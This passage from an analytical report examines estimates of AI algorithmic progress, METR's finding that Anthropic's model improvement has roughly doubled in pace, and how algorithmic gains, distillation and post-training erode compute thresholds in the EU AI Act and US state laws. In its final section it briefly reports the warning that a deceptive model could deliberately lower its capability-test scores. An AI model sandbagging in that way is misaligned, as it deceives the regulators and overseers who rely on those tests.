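If the second formula is true, algorithms are always ahead of compute, and compute grows 4-fold a year, then capability grows 16-fold a year. An analyst who divides out the growth in compute would attribute the remaining 4-fold a year to algorithmic progress, although it also comes from the growth in compute. If compute stops growing, measured algorithmic progress immediately drops to zero, however good the new algorithms are.

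Forethought estimates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing, and 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At those rates, a thousandfold gain from algorithms alone would take about 5.5 years with growing compute or 11 years with constant compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, and without it a thousandfold gain would take more than 50 years. A forecast that assumes constant compute therefore depends heavily on whether someone finds another improvement as large as the Transformer.

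Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that researchers may have favoured large-scale algorithms only because compute was growing. In principle, they could already know a design that would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use it well. On this account, they know of no such design because nobody has a reason to look for algorithms that nobody can run or test. Researchers who faced a lasting limit on compute, or who asked an AI to improve itself on a fixed budget, might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

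The NanoGPT speedrun partly tests this reply, since its entrants work on a small model of fixed size. The rate of 1.6-fold a year supports Gundlach and colleagues, while the rate of 5.5-fold a year, which credits the whole gain to the two years of the contest, supports the reply. But the speedrun is a poor stand-in for a large company that has switched its whole research budget to small runs.

The rate seems likely to fall somewhat in either case. The reply explains how progress could recover once researchers change direction, but that would take time, and the reply does not explain why the old rate would continue without a break.

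Forethought argues that scale dependence could move a forecast in either direction. If improvements are scale-independent, researchers draw them from one fixed pool, and the past rate is a reasonable guide to the future. If they are scale-dependent, each increase in compute opens a new pool. The past rate at fixed compute is then lower than people thought, which suggests slower progress. But the past rate is also a worse guide, because a pool that opens at 10³² FLOP might be much richer than the one at 10²⁷. The effect of a halt in compute growth could therefore depend heavily on when it happened.

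More compute also makes scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. A new method has to beat a baseline that people have spent years tuning, and a method with a small advantage can lose to it. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer. A badly built Transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice the difference immediately. On this view, compute growth speeds up algorithmic research even if researchers don't become more skilled.

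### Are solvers and chess engines a fair guide?

Forecasters who distrust the short record for language models can look at older fields, as Grace did in 2013. Progress in those fields was mostly slower. Integer programming sped up 50-fold over about twenty years, or 1.2-fold a year, and Stockfish sped up 32-fold between versions 3 and 13, or about 1.5-fold a year. Algorithms alone would take 35 years to deliver a thousandfold gain at the integer programming rate and 16 years at the Stockfish rate.

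The case for using these fields is that they have long records and testers can run old and new programs on the same machine, which removes some of the guesswork in the language-model estimates. Part of AI research also resembles solver engineering, because making a training program reach a fixed loss sooner is a well-defined optimisation problem with a checkable result, and hundreds of small improvements add up, as they did in CPLEX and Stockfish.

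The strongest reason against forecasting AI progress from solver speedups is that language models also improve through better training data, and linear programming solvers do not. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from newer training text and only a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes. Another difference is that the largest solver speedups came from avoiding exponential search, as when clause learning prevents a million repeated contradictions. Training a language model involves no such search tree, so it has no obvious counterpart to a problem that takes 32 hours with the old program and three seconds with the new one.

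A field's age matters too, though the direction of its effect is less clear. SAT and linear programming are mature fields where specialists refine methods for a fixed problem. AI is younger, and as recently as 2017 a fairly simple new design, the Transformer, could still change the whole field. This suggests that AI is progressing faster for now, but that its rate may fall towards the solvers' rate as the field matures.

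Chess is the closest of these fields to AI. A chess engine can always improve, as a language model can, and Stockfish has relied on a trained neural network since 2020. But the speedups measured in chess leave out the compute used to train that network, and AI forecasts need to include training compute.

The yearly rates from these fields therefore transfer poorly, but the finding that measured gains grow with task difficulty does carry over. Linear programming solvers improved most on the largest models, Stockfish's speedup was larger in long games than in short ones, and the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute. This is a reason to distrust any single rate, including one taken from language models.

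### How the rate can decide whether progress feeds on itself

Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that this loop would keep accelerating, with no growth in researchers or compute, if the product of three quantities is above 1: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's combined score from many tests), and the number of index points gained per unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

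The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. It puts the points gained at 6.5. For the loop to be strong enough, one extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5). The paper estimates the actual figure at 9%, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. On these numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough.

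The same paper lists five estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Putting each of them into its formula gives these thresholds:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5 (frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3 (perplexity) | 15% |
| 3.5 (all of training) | 13% |
| 10 (all of training) | 7% |

With the 10-fold rate, the estimated 9% is enough and the conclusion reverses, but this is not convincing because the value of compute, set here at 6.5, depends on the same data as the rate. An analyst who thinks extra compute does little for capability will credit algorithms with more progress, but must also use a value below 6.5. Combining a 10-fold rate with 6.5 would mean that algorithms alone add 15 points to the index each year. That is about the whole rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, which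 took more than a year and also benefited from more compute. A forecaster should take the rate and the value of compute from the same set of tests, but the paper's 3 and 6.5 come from different sets.

The 9% is also uncertain. The paper calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate but also suggests the return to each point is rising.

### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

These rates describe past years, and progress may since have sped up. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the team was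 not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

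The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. With models from every developer, the acceleration is 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An earlier analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for the benchmarks it runs itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with the release of Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding unreleased internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to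 1.9.

METR's baseline may make the later pace look faster than it should because, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline for its own threshold, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Days before Cotra's post, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

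METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Readers cannot check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that a forecaster would need.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, instead works backwards from the doubling. If effective compute is growing twice as fast on a logarithmic scale and physical compute is growing as before, algorithms must account for all of the increase, so their growth rate must have more than doubled. Cotra puts the increase at 2.5- to 3-fold. The exact figure depends on how fast algorithms were improving before. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year, the old rates imply:

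| Old algorithmic gain per year | New gain per year | Increase in the growth rate | Implied speedup of research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 | 4.9-fold | 24-fold |
| 3 | 36 | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 10 | 400 | 2.6-fold | 7-fold |

The last column follows Cotra's simplifying assumption that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the increase. Cotra then adds an allowance for good ideas becoming harder to find and settles on a speedup of about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain of 12-fold, but that figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. The slower the past rate, the larger the implied effect of AI on research today.

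### What well-specified tasks leave out

METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that can be graded. Because a program can check the answers, developers can use reinforcement learning directly on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes the same point about METR's result, while noting that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

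*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on checkable work, the length of task that leading models can complete has kept growing exponentially.

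This gap matters because AI research needs both kinds of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a research process with two necessary parts whose costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even an infinite gain in that part would at most double the efficiency of the whole process. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI also began to improve the other part.

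METR found something similar even on a checkable problem, speeding up NanoGPT training. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The study dates from July 2026, so newer agents may get further before levelling off.

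## How algorithmic progress erodes compute thresholds in law

Several laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more compute than a threshold written into the law. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, so models below the threshold can eventually reach some capabilities that required exceeding it when the law passed. Estimates of how soon this happens depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

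### Why lawmakers count training compute

Lawmakers want to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, preferably before anyone builds them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute for this. Before training starts, a developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of processors, so companies plan them carefully and know their compute in advance. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) gives this planning as a reason why developers can notify regulators early.

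Companies that rent out processors can also confirm how much compute a training run used without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, most small firms and universities stay below a high threshold. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a higher estimate for a 10²⁵ run, tens of millions of euros, perhaps because Heim and Koessler chose optimistic prices and left out staff and experiments.

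Compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually means more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect. Algorithmic progress weakens the link between compute and loss, because a later developer can reach the same loss with less compute.

### The thresholds in December 2026

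The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and therefore classifies it as a model with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026). California, New York and Illinois chose 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*, amending the state's RAISE Act; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315).

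| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Further duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No revenue test | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
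| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in California, and file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in New York | As in New York, with the safety framework and yearly independent audits starting in 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU threshold is more flexible than the others. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue, based on the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In the three states, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a "frontier model", regardless of its capabilities.

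### How fast a threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, it falls tenfold in log(10) / log(*a*) years. The table shows this for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall | What the rate measures | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Small model of fixed size, same text | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
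| 2.8-fold | Equal prediction of text (halving in 8 months) | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | Equal capability across many tests | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | Matching a score that others have reached, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | The same, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Developers of such a model could get below the state thresholds almost immediately, and below the EU's after the time in the third column. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover such a model for between seven months and five years longer.

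Which row applies depends on the regulator's goal. One goal might be to predict when a model will first be able to help someone build a biological weapon. That model will most likely come from one of the largest developers, and the law covers it if its training run exceeds the threshold. As long as the leading runs stay well above 10²⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress brings the date forward, but the law still covers the model. The 6-fold rate is best for predicting that date because it comes from record-setting models, while the 2.8-fold rate describes pretraining alone. The model could still fall below the threshold if a leading developer gets a better model from a smaller run, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

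If the regulator is worried about the capability spreading to smaller developers, the catch-up rates matter more. Suppose a leading developer first reaches the capability with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Once the compute requirement has fallen fivefold, others can match it while staying just below the state thresholds. That takes about seven months if the requirement falls 16-fold a year, and about 19 months at 2.8-fold. For a small developer that trains from scratch on public text, without copying from a leading model, the rate may be closer to 1.6-fold, which would take more than three years. The 60-fold rate is a poor basis for law because it depends heavily on a few models released within months of each other.

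### Smaller savings in smaller runs

All of these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in every run. But in Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is more than four times larger at the scale of the leading runs of 2023 than at the scale of those of 2017. A regulator who measured such a gain in the largest runs and applied it to a small developer would overstate that developer's progress.

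In a hypothetical example, a new training method is worth a tenfold increase in compute to a developer who trains with 10²⁷ FLOP, but only a threefold increase to one who trains with 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller developer can now match an old run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It still cannot reach a capability that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP, although the tenfold gain measured at the frontier would suggest that it could. If most improvements work this way, thresholds erode more slowly for small developers than the frontier rates imply.

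Large developers may also be the only ones able to find some improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms, and some innovations require training large models. This need for compute would slow the erosion of thresholds further if governments also limited access to it. But a small developer can adopt a published method without repeating the experiments behind it, so the need for compute restrains the discovery of new algorithms more than their spread.

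### Distillation and compute spent after the main run

Small developers can use distillation to get around the scale problem, because it can produce abilities that the same compute would not produce from scratch. If a student model needs 3% of its teacher's training compute, as DistilBERT did, the student of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would need 3 × 10²⁵, well below the state thresholds.

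An early text from the New York State Senate counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. According to JD Supra, the version signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended law has no such clause, and neither do California's or Illinois's laws. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering distilled models, since Recital 111 counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. That would include the compute used to run a teacher model when it generates examples for its student, but the recital does not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

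Developers also improve models after pretraining. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards their 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and the EU counts fine-tuning towards its 10²⁵. This does little to stop the erosion, because these later stages can add a lot of capability with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, while probably adding less than 20% to the compute used. A model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then count as at most 1.2 × 10²⁵ but perform like one pretrained with 10²⁶. Algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold a year would take 2.2 years to produce the same erosion.

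Part of that gain came from models reasoning longer when they answer, and no law in the table counts the compute used to generate answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing this kind of compute, finds that every compute-based regime it surveys also leaves it out. It also lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that let a developer reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for each answer.

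*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a measure that includes the compute used for answers. This would describe a model's potential better, but it would lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that it can be known before release. Nobody knows in advance how much compute users will use for each answer, and users of a freely downloadable model can use as much as they like.

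### Is a crude proxy good enough?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a bad basis for these laws because its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of Hooker's reasons is that a count of training compute leaves out gains from compute used after training.

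Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They argue that thresholds should only be a first filter, used to determine which developers have to notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine which safety measures a model needs. They criticize Hooker's paper for neglecting this function and misrepresenting the laws that already use thresholds.

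This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model pays for some tests and can then ask for relief, but nobody is obliged to run the tests that would reveal the danger of a model below the threshold. Algorithmic progress mainly causes this second kind of error. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models if someone notices them. The US states have no equivalent power, so Hooker's objection applies more strongly to them.

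Heim and Koessler also suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower than current capabilities would justify, to leave a margin for improvements made after pretraining. The first reasoning models would have used up that whole margin. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pretraining to be incremental and not to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. They define the tiers of models in steps of ten, so a tenfold gain is roughly one generation, and their expectation held for the first reasoning models, though narrowly.

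Pilz and colleagues offer a different reason to keep thresholds. Better algorithms let small developers do what only large ones could do before, but large developers can use the same algorithms to go further. If everyone has equal access to them, the developers with the most compute will keep discovering new capabilities first. Their lead may be even wider, because they have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some of their methods secret. A law that covers only the largest training runs would then cover the first model with each dangerous capability.

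Pilz and colleagues write that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and recommend that governments use that time to prepare defences before the capability spreads. How long governments have depends on how quickly other developers catch up, and a developer can end the interval at once by publishing a model's parameters. Defences may also fail where attackers have a lasting advantage, which Pilz and colleagues suggest could be true of biotechnology.

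California's legislators similarly wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### Ways to update a threshold

Updating a compute threshold requires deciding what it is for. A threshold meant to keep covering the same capabilities has to fall at the rate of algorithmic progress, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes thresholds that rise so that they affect only a few systems.

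If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and the compute of leading runs grows 4-fold, then after two years the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would have to fall to 1.3 × 10²⁴ to keep covering models of the same capability, or rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ to keep covering only the leading runs. These figures are 125-fold apart.

Lowering a threshold also brings in developers with less money, because compute keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for the compute that a dollar buys. At their prices, a capability that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $3.3 million in 2.2 years, a sum that many start-ups could raise. They therefore describe algorithmic progress as an argument for either raising or lowering a threshold. They also treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, since society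 may get better at coping with a given capability.

| Method | Laws that use it | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | California, New York, Illinois | Compute of leading models, and how fast the compute for dangerous capabilities falls |
| Delegated power to amend | EU | The same |
| Indexing to a formula | None of the four | Compute of the largest run, or a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress |
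| Revenue test | California, New York, Illinois, alongside compute | Company revenue |
| Capability test | EU, alongside compute | Scores on tests of relevant abilities |

#### Reviews and delegated powers

California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the Legislature then decides whether to act. New York's first report with recommended changes is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Illinois's law will by then have been in effect for two years. Over two years, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 8-fold if algorithmic progress is 2.8-fold a year, and 256-fold if it is 16-fold a year. A yearly review is frequent enough for the slower rate. At the faster rate, the compute needed for a capability could fall far below the threshold before the first recommendation arrives, and legislators would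 still have to vote on the change.

California's instructions also steer the department towards a higher threshold. The department must keep the definition of a "frontier model" aimed at models at the frontier. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria and capability tests do badly, so the department will most likely recommend keeping compute as the measure and changing the number of operations.

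In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because a faster chip does not change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do. The reference makes more sense if the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, as the Commission says it is, because cheaper hardware allows more developers to cross a fixed threshold.

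#### Indexing

An indexed threshold would adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler give the example of one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. This requires a reliable compute figure for that model, which companies often keep secret. Developers also could not be sure before training where the threshold would be when they finished. Because the threshold would rise with the frontier, it would release older capabilities from oversight faster than a fixed threshold does.

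Lowering a legal threshold each year to match algorithmic progress requires a yearly rate, and the published estimates vary too widely to write one into law. After one year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to 6 × 10²⁵ if progress were 1.6-fold a year, and to 2 × 10²⁴ if it were 60-fold. Legislators could instead define the threshold in effective compute, but Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Regulators would have to choose a performance measure, and a model's effective compute would depend on which one they chose. Companies can use effective compute internally, where they have the data and control the tests.

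#### Revenue

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York replaced the compute test for its heaviest duties with a revenue test. The earlier test, $100 million in total spending on compute for frontier models, would have weakened as training became cheaper. A revenue test does not weaken when algorithms improve, and accountants already measure revenue.

In all three states, however, the revenue test applies on top of the 10²⁶ threshold. A start-up that uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match a leading model has no duties under either test. A rich company's safety framework has to cover only its models above the threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with other general-purpose models but do not require it. Lawmakers could extend the framework to every general-purpose model from a company above the revenue limit. This would not require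 measuring algorithmic progress, but it would still leave out small developers.

#### Capability tests

A capability test measures what the law is concerned with. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the EU to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks among other tools, even if its compute is below 10²⁵. The Commission can also weigh the number of users, the quality of the training data and other criteria in an annex to the Act. The three states leave capability tests to the largest developers, who must describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This is close to the two-stage arrangement Heim and Koessler recommend, but only for models that have already crossed the compute threshold.

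Capability tests are hard to use as the first trigger. Nobody can run them before training, and a model that fails to show a dangerous ability may show it with a better prompt. Heim and Koessler also warn that a company, or a deceptive model, could deliberately lower the score. The same model can also get a different result when given 20 times as much room to reason. A law based on capability would therefore have to specify the questions, the pass mark and the compute allowed per answer, and regulators would have to replace the questions as models learned to answer them all.
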